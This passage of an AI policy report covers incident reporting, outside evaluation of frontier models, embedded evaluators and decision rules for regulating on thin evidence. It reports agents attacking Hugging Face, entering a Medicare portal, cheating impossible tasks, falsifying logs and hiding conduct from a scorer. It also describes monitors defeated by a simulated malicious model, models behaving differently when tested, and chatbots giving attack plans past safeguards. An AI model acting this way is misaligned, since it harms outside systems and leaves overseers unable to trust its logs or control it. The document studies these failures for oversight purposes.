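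Companies can fairly object to the burden of reporting when several authorities want the same facts in different forms. The engineers who have to explain an incident within 72 hours may still be trying to contain it. A short first notice followed by a full report would reduce the pressure. According to Davis Polk, New York's office may also accept compliance with federal incident reporting rules in place of its own, so one report could eventually satisfy both.

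Too many reports would also hurt regulators. OpenAI's review covered billions of agent runs, and a duty to report every odd action would overwhelm a small office in the way Wagner feared. A better rule might require immediate notice when a model enters someone else's system without permission, and a simple monthly count of less serious failures. Officials could then ask for the records behind any count that rose sharply.

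Secrecy does the least harm when at least one person outside the company can see what is being kept secret. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report on incidents without naming the companies, but there are so few developers that the report may have to be vague to keep them anonymous. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, observes that for now AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. The same is true of their disputes with staff. An official authorized to read confidential files could have heard OpenAI's reasons for the three dismissals and the researchers' answers, then told the public who was right without revealing the company's secrets.

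## Outside testing and inspection of AI systems

When an employee tells officials about a safety test, the officials have to trust her memory and honesty. Outside evaluators, who test a model or review its developer's safety claims, can rerun the test or read its record. They can also count how often a model misbehaves, and others with the same access can repeat the count. Testimony is still the better source on what executives knew and why they went ahead.

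Outside evaluators usually see only what an AI company has agreed to show them, so officials who receive an evaluator's findings need to know what access the evaluator had.

### Levels of access

| Access | What an evaluator can learn | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | Whether an ordinary customer can get harmful help | Unreleased models |
| A model before release | What the model can do, while the developer can still delay it | How the developer trained the model and uses it |
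| The model's written reasoning | Whether the model knew it was breaking a rule | Any reasoning the model did not write down |
| Internal documents and staff | What the company knew and how it monitors its models | Documents that nobody mentions |
| A desk inside the company | Which records exist and what worries the staff | Whatever the company declares off limits |

Frontier models usually write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The leading American developers generally show customers only a summary of it. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) read original chains of thought from the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. The agents had recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and had joined in anyway. A list of their actions would not have shown whether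 they understood this.

Documents can show how a company judged its own work. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic supplied five passages that it had removed from its public risk report, a draft of its internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. In an earlier review, METR (2025) also interviewed key employees. A reviewer working inside the company can also hear about a test in conversation and then ask for the results, which an outsider might not know to request.

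More access usually makes the evaluator more dependent on the company. Anyone can open a chatbot account, but an evaluator who needs an Anthropic laptop depends on Anthropic to provide it.

### Four examples

The four cases below range from a test that no company knew about to an investigation on a developer's premises. The broadest is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI internally.

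| Case | Who consented | What the outsiders saw | Time | Who could redact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Government Accountability Office, chatbot tests | No company; the tests were covert | Four public chatbots | Under 12 hours of testing for each | The office itself |
| UK AI Security Institute, tests before release | The developer | Unreleased models | Often a short period | The institute withholds sensitive material |
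| METR, Frontier Risk Report | Four developers | Internal models, their raw reasoning and company information | A four-week assessment window | Each company, for its own information |
| METR, Hugging Face investigation | OpenAI | Agents' messages and transcripts, and nine researchers | Six days on the premises | OpenAI, for anything not public |

### The covert test of four chatbots

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in the spring of 2026 and released its report on 18 November. It randomly assigned two of the chatbots to a scenario involving explosives and two to an attack on the electricity grid. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that each chatbot eventually helped, after safeguards such as refusals and account suspensions had failed. GAO consulted experts and judged the plans largely viable.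 CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026) reports that the plans contained mistakes, such as roads in the wrong place.

GAO accepted that many of the details were already on the internet, but thought the chatbots had done in hours what could have taken weeks or months. Anthropic objected that GAO had not established what someone could do without AI, so the tests did not measure how much the chatbots had helped. The criticism is fair, and a second team with only a search engine would have provided the comparison.

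GAO tested each chatbot only once, and it also agreed with Anthropic that this was too few trials for statistical significance and that the results could not support a ranking of the four products. Even so, four successes in four tests make it unlikely that the safeguards usually held. If investigators with this much skill and time had a 50% chance of succeeding in each test, and the tests were independent, their chance of succeeding in all four would be 1 in 16.

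The companies said that they had improved their products since the tests. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that OpenAI tried the requests on its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which refused those that had led to three answers OpenAI said fell short of its policies. That is encouraging, but a real attacker would reword a refused request. One company pointed out that about a third of more than 300 prompts were refused and another third produced harmless answers. Kevin Walsh of GAO replied that the investigators still got what they wanted. When an attack could kill many people, a single success matters more than the average result.

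Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the study and plans an early hearing on AI risks, will chair the Homeland Security Committee from January 2027. According to FedScoop, she will look into requiring more rigorous testing. GAO's findings will help her with public chatbots, but they cannot cover the more powerful models that companies use internally, because covert testers cannot access those.

### Government testing institutes

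The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government's technology department, tests models before release when developers allow it. In 2024, for example, the institute and its American counterpart tested OpenAI's o1. The American institute found that o1 solved 45 per cent of 40 public cybersecurity exercises, compared with 35 per cent for the best other model it tested. Both institutes warned that they had limited time for testing.

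GAO could tell Congress only about products that millions of people were already using. The British institute can test AI systems before release and warn developers while they still have time to strengthen their safeguards. But it is not a regulator and cannot block a release, so developers can ignore its warnings.

In a 2024 account of its approach, the institute said it would publish only selected results and withhold proprietary, sensitive and national security information. British ministers may therefore know much more about a model than the public does. Some secrecy is useful, since a detailed report on a model's skill at hacking could help hackers. But members of parliament cannot tell from the published results whether ministers ignored a warning.

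The institute's staff can also make their own discoveries, as they did with Claude Mythos 5's unauthorised actions on the internet. Wijk and colleagues cite an incident report from the institute in noting that agents from companies other than OpenAI have also improvised message boards. A government that tests models from several developers can notice such a pattern earlier than any single developer can.

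### METR's report on four companies

METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It assessed the agents' means, motive and opportunity by giving the models eight open-ended challenge tasks as well as standard benchmarks, studying incidents that the companies had reported to it privately, and asking how the companies monitored their agents.

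METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that in February and March 2026, AI agents plausibly could have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from a company that was actively looking, or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected this to change substantially within months. It also found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.

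Some of the evidence on monitoring came from a METR researcher who worked inside Anthropic for three weeks, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*. He played a malicious model and defeated the existing monitors with modest effort. However, he had planned in private notes, and METR thought that monitors able to read them would have caught him almost immediately. Current models have to plan in written reasoning that monitors can read, so METR concluded that these models would find the monitors very hard to defeat. This conclusion holds only while models reason in text that people can read.

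None of the four companies could veto the report, but each could remove or anonymise its own non-public information. METR flagged a redaction only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also withdraw without METR disclosing it, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company started and then left.

METR is unusually frank about what it gave up under these terms. It left out some unflattering claims that it thought were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. A regulator would have wanted those comparisons when deciding which developer to inspect first.

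### Six days at OpenAI

METR's report supports Kokotajlo's statement to the Senate that METR had six days at OpenAI and was restricted to one incident. Its three investigators were first due to spend two days on site, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. OpenAI then invited them back for 5 and 6 August and for 15 and 16 August.

OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. The scope excluded whether the misbehaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it had arisen in training, and how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. Kokotajlo's "only allowed" fairly describes these limits, though it leaves out the two extensions and applies only to this investigation. METR had already documented dozens of incidents at the major AI companies in its Frontier Risk Report, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging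 Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

The extra visits greatly improved the evidence. At first the researchers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. On the third visit they received 1,196, chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the main message board. They could then check for gaps in a way that is not possible with a witness's recollections. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. If a tenth of the messages had come from agents missing from the data, about ten of the 100 should have had no match. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board.

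The investigators could not question the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers had no access either. The three investigators could not read more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they had another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, do most of the reading. That model had itself supplied the other 5 per cent or so of the agents. It sometimes missed data, reported differences that did not exist, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. The investigators noticed no lies, but they were not confident they would have detected one.

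They still learnt a lot about the agents' motives. An estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs in the cybersecurity exercise cannot be broken into in the required way, so many agents had impossible tasks and started looking for ways to cheat. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked. They also feared that the scorer would read their transcripts, though OpenAI had not set up such a check. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had falsified small passages as experiments. These passages were easy to spot, but regulators who rely on a developer's logs will have to consider that a model may have altered the logs.

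OpenAI could redact any non-public information from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*. It limited the public version to thirty quotations from the agents' reasoning, whereas the private version had more than 100. The researchers state in the public version that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted. One reader argued in the LessWrong discussion of the report that no other industry would call such a report independent. The researchers admit that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their judgement calls, but they stand by their conclusions.

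### Evaluators with desks

After the summer's incidents, Amodei and Altman both promised to host embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with close to employee-level access. Anthropic announced the first substantial arrangement on 15 October 2026. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

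Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can demand narrowly defined redactions, but METR may publicly question them as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. These terms are better than those METR had for its Frontier Risk Report, where it mentioned only the redactions it thought mattered most. Public pressure may have contributed to the change. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish, and a person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more open.

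Other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of the company's August risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic has also created a middle level, where evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. Officials who read that "an independent evaluator" has examined Anthropic should ask which terms applied.

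OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers. It will publish two reports.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one kind. It had proposed a broader survey.
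- Transluce will spend six weeks on the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, but cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Apollo can report that OpenAI asked for a redaction and explain how this affects its conclusions. But it can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer tells Apollo that a manager shortened a test and no record of it exists, OpenAI can keep the details out of the report by declining to confirm them. Apollo may then tell readers that OpenAI declined, which at least gives a regulator something to ask about.

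Mowshowitz welcomes the projects but argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise. The evaluators can talk only to certain people and have no access to OpenAI's internal messaging system. None of the four is checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn make similar criticisms. They have a grievance against the company, but they also worked closely with METR on the Hugging Face investigation. Anyone can compare Altman's promise with the published terms.

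The November projects have had little time to produce results, but shorter visits have already been useful. On 22 October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR also published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November. The first review came five days after Anthropic announced the desks, so they probably contributed little to it.

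### What American rules provide

Most testing of unreleased models in the United States is voluntary. The federal body responsible, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), needs a developer's agreement to test a model before release. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology and was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. OpenAI said in 2025 that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and that the company had fixed them within one business day.

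A June 2026 executive order addresses early access to new models but leaves it voluntary. A developer that is confident in a model has more reason to share it than one whose own tests went badly. When a company is about to release a well-known product, officials and journalists can at least notice that nobody outside the company tested it first, but a refusal to share an internal model might never become known.

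Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Associated Press reported that the accord covers the companies' internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that President Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. The accord is not legally enforceable. OpenAI presents its November agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the accord, so the accord may produce only a few pilot projects with an agreed scope unless the overseer asks for more.

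Illinois, unlike California, has an audit law. Auditors normally compare what a company does with a standard or with its own promises. They can catch a developer that skips a test it promised to run, but they may miss a danger that neither the standard nor the promises cover. Finding such dangers requires evaluators who are free to experiment.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, would require testing through a programme run by the Department of Energy, but Congress has not passed it. A developer that broke the law would pay at least US$1 million for each day of the violation, whereas the maximum under SB 53 is US$1 million per violation. If the bill passed, the department would have to compete with developers for people who could interpret the information it received.

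### When the company controls the door

Evaluators who need a company's permission to do their work know they can lose it. METR writes that its work depends on strong working relationships with companies and that this affected how it designed the Frontier Risk Report. A reader commenting on its summary said more bluntly that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

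Defenders of voluntary access can point out that it has produced findings unwelcome to the companies. OpenAI let outsiders publish a detailed account of its agents' attack, and later let them test its monitoring. A company that removed a respected evaluator partway through would also attract suspicion. But that deterrent works only if people find out about the removal, so the silent exit in METR's first agreements was an important concession.

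Evaluators can partly protect themselves by agreeing on terms before they see anything. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. A term requiring both sides to announce and explain an early departure would also help. But a company can still refuse to renew the contract. Legislators could remove this dependence on the company's consent by making embedded evaluators compulsory, as several proposals would.

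### Too few evaluators, and too close

Anthropic granted six independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks, and compared the arrangement with the resident inspectors whom regulators place in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He says that banks get whole teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of established procedure, and that six researchers will spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents.

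He is right about the numbers, but the evaluators do not have to read everything. They can draw random samples, as the Hugging Face investigators did, and concentrate on the most dangerous activities. AI can also do much of the reading. Wijk and colleagues say they could not have finished their investigation in the time available without it, though they used about US$400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI supplied for free. A poorly funded agency could do the same only if the developer paid, which would give the agency a new reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

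Independence is a harder problem, because the organisations that understand frontier models often do business with the companies that make them. The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consulting company whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should do no other significant business with the developers they assess.

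Government bodies have faced the same difficulty. Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* announced in early 2025 that the company would develop tests with the US AI Safety Institute and that developers could choose whether to share their results with the government. Scale's main business was preparing training data for AI developers, and a few months later Meta bought nearly half of the company. Officials could then no longer treat Scale as an outsider when it assessed Meta or Meta's rivals, even if its tests were excellent.

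METR does not accept payment for its assessments, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but it does accept free computing credits and needs continued access to the systems it tests. Its staff also belong to the same small circle of experts as many witnesses and advisers, so agreement among them is weaker confirmation than it looks.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell when people are testing it may behave better than usual. Anthropic reported in its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model sometimes said it thought it was being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with that suspicion, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests. Outside testers would need access to a model's internals to run this experiment, which a chat window doesn't provide.

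The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were in a test and misbehaved anyway, while trying to hide it from a scorer they wrongly believed would read their transcripts. Their behaviour depended less on whether they were being tested than on what they thought the examiner would look at. An evaluator might therefore learn a lot by telling groups of agents different things about how closely anyone will check their work, and comparing what they do.

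Evaluators can also study how models behave in real use. METR's Frontier Risk Report put little weight on staged demonstrations of misbehaviour and relied more on real incidents. Apollo plans to examine whether OpenAI's models have tried to subvert their developers during ordinary internal work. Doing real work for an employee gives a model fewer signs that it is being tested, although a capable model might still infer that someone will read the logs.

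Records of past runs also help evaluators find failures that a small test would probably miss. In July 2026, Anthropic searched transcripts it already held and found an incident in about one run in 23,500. If every run carried that risk, an evaluator who carried out 1,000 new runs would have about a 4 per cent chance of seeing at least one incident, and would need about 70,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance.

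## Deciding when to regulate on incomplete evidence

Outside testing takes months, and developers keep training new models in the meantime. By the time the Government Accountability Office published its chatbot tests, for example, OpenAI already had a newer model. A government that waits for such evidence may find it out of date, but acting without it risks writing a rule against a danger that doesn't exist or overlooking a real one.

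### Early ignorance and late control

The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can still change its course easily, but it knows too little about the harm to justify interfering. Later it knows enough, but other products, jobs and habits have come to depend on the technology. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his conclusion that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

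A frontier model can pass from the early stage to the late one in a day. While only the developer's own staff use the model, the developer can retrain or withhold it. Once thousands of businesses have built products on it, withdrawing it hurts them too. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can copy them, and Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can then recall the model.

Bengio and colleagues describe a similar problem, which they call the evidence dilemma. Regulators must choose between acting early on thin evidence and waiting while the public is exposed to risk. Bengio and colleagues warn that acting too early can entrench rules that don't work. Collingridge worried about technologies becoming hard to change, but rules can too. A licensing agency has staff and a budget to protect, and companies that have paid for licences may want newcomers to pay as well. Both the agency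 and the companies could defend the system long after evidence had shown it to be useless.

Governments have sometimes escaped Collingridge's dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article covering about forty years, finds that governments did well when a technology was new but the way it caused harm was familiar. They also did well with nuclear power and aviation. Nobody could calculate those risks reliably, but a limited number of competent organisations ran the systems and almost everyone accepted strict controls. In the 1970s, scientists paused some early experiments that combined DNA from different organisms while experts assessed the danger, then resumed them under tighter laboratory rules. No catastrophe followed, though the article says this may have been luck.

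The article lists AI among the hard cases because the term covers many activities with different risks, and a law aimed at all of them could easily restrict the wrong ones. Frontier models are a narrower target. Only a few companies train them, and some of the risks are familiar, since a break-in does much the same damage whether a person or an AI agent carries it out. But strict controls on AI lack the political agreement that existed for nuclear safety. Losing control of an AI system would also be a new kind of harm, and governments have been slower to act and more divided when the cause of harm was new.

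Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions that they could correct cheaply. According to Genus and Stirling, he was wary of technologies that have long lead times, come in large units, and need a lot of capital and specialised infrastructure. The data centres that run frontier models have all four features. His advice also applies to regulations themselves.

### A decision with numbers

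Suppose officials think there is a 20 per cent chance that a new model is dangerous. If it is, it would do harm costing 100 without a rule. A rule would cost 10, whether or not the model is dangerous, and would prevent all the harm still to come. Never regulating has an expected cost of 0.2 × 100 = 20, while regulating now costs 10, so the present evidence justifies the rule.

Officials could instead wait for a test and regulate only if the model fails it. The test detects a dangerous model 90 per cent of the time and raises a false alarm about a safe one 10 per cent of the time. While officials wait, a share *d* of the harm occurs. (For a single disaster, *d* is the chance that it strikes before the result arrives.) Waiting has three expected costs:

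- Harm before the result costs 0.2 × 100 × *d* = 20*d*.
- The rule follows a correct alarm with probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 and a false alarm with probability 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, so it costs 0.26 × 10 = 2.6.
- A dangerous model that passes the test does the rest of its harm, which costs 0.2 × 0.1 × 100 × (1 − *d*) = 2 − 2*d*.

These add up to 4.6 + 18*d*. If no harm occurs in the meantime, waiting costs less than half as much as acting now. The two options cost the same at *d* = 0.3, so officials should wait only if they expect less than 30 per cent of the harm to come before the result.

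If the test detects only 60 per cent of dangerous models, waiting costs 10 + 12*d*, which is never less than 10. Even an instant result would not help, because a model that passed would still have a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous. Its expected harm would be 10, the same as the cost of the rule, so officials would gain nothing by exempting it and would have no reason to wait for the result.

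Poor information can therefore be a reason to act sooner, even though opponents of a rule often say that the science is too uncertain. If better science isn't on its way, officials will be just as uncertain next year, and some of the harm will already have happened.

Tests of frontier models may be moving towards the 60 per cent case, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evaluation gap", in which pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. This gap could cause false alarms as well as missed dangers. If a test caught 90 per cent of dangerous models but also flagged half of the safe ones, the loss from waiting would be 7.8 + 18*d*, and the tie point would fall to about *d* = 0.12.

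### What the result depends on

Whether to wait depends heavily on the starting probability. The table shows how much of the harm would have to occur during the wait to make acting now the better choice.

| Chance that the model is dangerous | Test detects 90% | Test detects 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% of the harm | 75% |
| 15% | 47% | 25% |
| 20% | 30% | None |
| 30% | 13% | Acting now is always better |

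If the chance of harm is below 10 per cent, the rule costs more than the harm it would be expected to prevent. Officials who put the chance at 5 per cent should therefore not regulate the model if no useful test is coming. Poor information is a reason to do now whatever looks best on present evidence, so it supports regulation only if officials already think the danger outweighs the cost of the rule.

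The case for acting now also depends on how well the rule works. If the rule prevented only half of the remaining harm, acting now would cost 20 in total, the same as never acting. Waiting for the better test would cost 13.6 + 9*d*, and would be the best choice unless more than 71 per cent of the harm came before the test was ready. Rules written before anyone understands a danger are less likely to prevent it, which is a good argument for waiting.

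The calculation also assumes that officials cannot cancel the rule. Suppose instead that half of its cost falls before the test result and half after, and that officials drop the rule if the model passes. Acting now then costs 8.3 − 2*d* and waiting costs 3.3 + 18*d*. The value of *d* at which the two costs are equal falls from 0.3 to 0.25, so officials who can cancel the rule should act a little sooner. If a rule is likely to outlast its purpose, its true cost is higher than 10 and officials need stronger evidence to adopt it.

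Adding up the losses also doesn't show who bears them. The developer might bear most of the 10, while strangers suffer most of the 100. Genus and Stirling criticise Collingridge for not explaining how to decide who counts as affected by a technology, or how to give those people any influence. A developer that bears none of the harm will usually want to wait longer than the public should.

### How much evidence is enough?

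The two sides in the dispute over "evidence-based" AI policy disagree about how much evidence a government should have before it acts. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers argued that policymakers should require a high standard of evidence for a risk before adopting "highly committal" policies. Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz wanted governments to keep to existing rules until they understood what risk AI adds beyond that of ordinary computer systems. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider estimates of the probability of a catastrophe from future human-level AI meaningless, because there is no past data to check them against.

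Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies to the 20 per cent in the calculation. If nobody can show that 20 per cent is a better estimate than 5 per cent, the calculation could support either decision. But a government cannot avoid the problem by refusing to name a number. If it lets a model run without a rule that costs 10, it is acting as though the expected harm were less than 10.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) quote all three arguments and reply that demanding too much evidence favours delay. They argue that the available evidence is biased, partly because companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users. Microsoft corrected the problem but never published a report on its causes, so other researchers could not learn from it. Some harms are also harder to measure than others,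 and harms that have never happened leave no record, so a government that acts only on documented harm will neglect both kinds.

They also compare today's arguments for delay with earlier ones. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and members of Congress used similar language in 2024 when opposing California's SB 1047. The resemblance is a reason to be suspicious, but it doesn't show that the later critics were wrong. People also ask for more evidence when there is too little, and scientists knew far more about cigarettes in 1965 than anyone knew about catastrophic risks from AI in 2024.

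Casper and colleagues are more convincing when they distinguish substantive rules from process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, for example by banning a use. Process rules govern how developers work, for example by requiring them to register models, assess risks or report incidents. They argue that limited knowledge can justify postponing a ban but makes a reporting duty more urgent, because reporting produces the missing knowledge.

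The worked example supports them. With only the 60 per cent test, the lowest cost officials can achieve is 10. A reporting rule that costs 1 and prevents no harm by itself could be worthwhile if it raised the detection rate to 90 per cent. Waiting would then cost 5.6 + 18*d*, which is less than the cost of acting now if under 24 per cent of the harm occurred during the wait. The gain depends on the reports improving the test, and a one-page incident report of the kind SB 53 allows might improve it very little.

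Casper and colleagues are too quick to call the drawbacks of registration practically negligible. Reports about danger might overwhelm a small office and give officials a one-sided picture, because nobody has to file a report when a model works well. Critics fear that registration and reporting duties would lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the new information persuaded policymakers, which is a good answer if the information is balanced.

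They also allege that five of the 2024 article's seventeen authors left out their ties to companies, including Meta. A later version acknowledged unlisted affiliations without naming them. Readers should know about such ties, but the ties don't make the argument that drastic rules need strong evidence any better or worse.

The two sides are closer than the titles of their papers suggest. The 2024 article called for incident reporting and a registry, although it did not say what part regulators should play. Bommasani then helped write the California report, which recommended several disclosure duties. Most of the remaining disagreement concerns bans, licences and limits on development. These are expensive if the danger turns out to be imaginary, but few other measures could replace them if it is real.

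### Would haste hand the lead to China?

In the United States, the most prominent argument against acting early is that the country could lose the AI race to China. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, made it before and after the incidents of summer 2026. In March he called for a national framework but said that America would win the AI race only if government "resists the siren song of control" (Fox News, *Johnson says US will win AI race*). In September, after Dario Amodei had called for slower progress, Johnson said that if Congress rushed into an emergency session to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China" (Axadle, *US Politicians Back AI Development Despite Industry Warnings*). He said he wanted solutions, but not "some sort of emergency moratorium" (Phifer, 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*).

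If he is right, the rule costs more than 10. If the lost lead raised its cost to 25, regulating now would be worse than never regulating, which costs 20. Waiting for the 90 per cent test would cost 8.5 + 18*d*, which is less than either unless more than 64 per cent of the harm came before the result. So even someone who fully accepts the argument about China has good reason to want better tests and the power to act on the results.

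The argument is also stronger against a moratorium than against disclosure. America could plausibly lose its lead during a one-year pause, but a duty to report incidents takes very little time away from training models. China itself required developers to register models by early 2025, according to the survey by Casper and colleagues. To judge a rule between these extremes, legislators would need to know how many months ahead the American companies are and how many months the rule would delay them.

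Amodei accepts that the race matters. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that he wants Congress to combine domestic rules with tighter controls on exports of AI chips to China. This could preserve the American lead while developers slowed down, if the controls worked and China did not find other suppliers. Collingridge thought that competition between companies or countries made technologies harder to correct, because competitors concentrate on improving what they already have and stop looking for alternatives. On that view, even if Johnson is right about the race, it could be the reason that control comes too late.

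### Rules that wait for a capability

Legislators can also pass a law now whose strict provisions take effect only when a model is found to have a stated capability. Under such an "if-then" rule, for example, if a model could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, its developer could not release it until outside testers had tried and failed to get past its safeguards. Some developers have voluntarily made similar commitments.

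The main advantage of passing the law in advance is speed. Suppose 20 per cent of the harm occurs before a test result arrives, and another 20 per cent while legislators debate a response. The loss from waiting is then 11.8, which is larger than the loss from acting now. If the law is already in place, the second delay disappears and the loss from waiting falls to 8.2. It may also be easier to agree on a threshold before anyone knows which company will reach it first.

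Good tests matter even more under such a law, because the strict provisions never take effect if nobody notices the capability. With the 60 per cent test, the loss from waiting in this example would be 12.4 even without the legislative delay, so officials would do better to regulate at once.

The developer will usually see the capability first, but it has the least reason to look for it. A company that faces expensive duties if a model passes a threshold might run an easier test or none at all. The law would therefore have to specify the test and when the developer must run it, and cover models that only the developer's staff use. OpenAI's internal agents attacked Hugging Face and entered Australia's Medicare portal, so a test required only before public release could have come too late.

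Government testers would be more neutral, but the British and American institutes need a developer's permission to test an unreleased model. Amodei's proposal would remove that obstacle by making tests mandatory. Government agencies or organisations they license would run the tests, and the government could block both a model's release and its internal use. Stanton quotes him calling for a "well-defined administrative process" for such decisions, which would let a company challenge a bad test.

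Such a law would also make it safer for employees to speak out. If the law required a developer to act on a certain test result and the developer hid the result, an employee who revealed this would be reporting a violation, which whistleblower laws generally cover.

Legislators would also have to decide what counts as observing a capability. A law that applied only after proof that a model helps novices develop biological weapons would not have covered the 2025 models whose developers could not rule this out. A law that applied until developers ruled it out might cover almost every strong model for years. Scientists can describe the uncertainty, but legislators must choose whether developers or the public should bear it.

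A list of capabilities can only include dangers that someone has thought of. Legislators writing one in 2025 would probably have included hacking, but they might not have considered 1,200 agents organising themselves on a message board. An if-then law therefore also needs a general power to act on unforeseen dangers, with a higher standard of proof or a time limit to prevent abuse.

Amodei's proposed limit on using AI to build better AI is partly of this type. Under the proposal, a model with significantly greater capabilities than earlier ones could not help develop its successors until a waiting period had passed. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* gives the period as 60 to 90 days. Anthropic currently makes its own new models wait 14 days. The company may fear that rivals would overtake it if it alone waited longer, which is an argument for a law that binds all of them. But somebody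 would have to decide what "significantly greater" means, and the first company to face the question would have a strong incentive to call its new model a small improvement.

### Did incidents move governments more than warnings?

Experts had warned about powerful AI for years before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Governments took many actions on AI in the second half of 2026, but most of those actions have more than one plausible cause, so it is hard to tell from them whether governments respond mainly to incidents.

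| Government action in 2026 | What preceded it | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary US security review of new models, early August | OpenAI's disclosure of the attack, 21 July | An executive order in June had already dealt with early access to models |
| First binding EU requests for information, August | The same disclosure | The Commission's enforcement powers began that month, as the 2024 act had laid down |
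| Senator Hawley's letter to OpenAI, 9 September | Reports on the attack, 26 August | Jacob Coxon's resignation and warning, 8 September |
| White House accord, 29 September | The attack and the Medicare breach | Warnings from insiders, and the companies' wish to avoid binding rules |
| California's lawsuit against OpenAI, 16 November | The attack | None that could replace it, since the suit is about the attack |
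| Senators' calls for examiners or a pause, late November | Anonymous warnings from employees | The midterm elections earlier that month |

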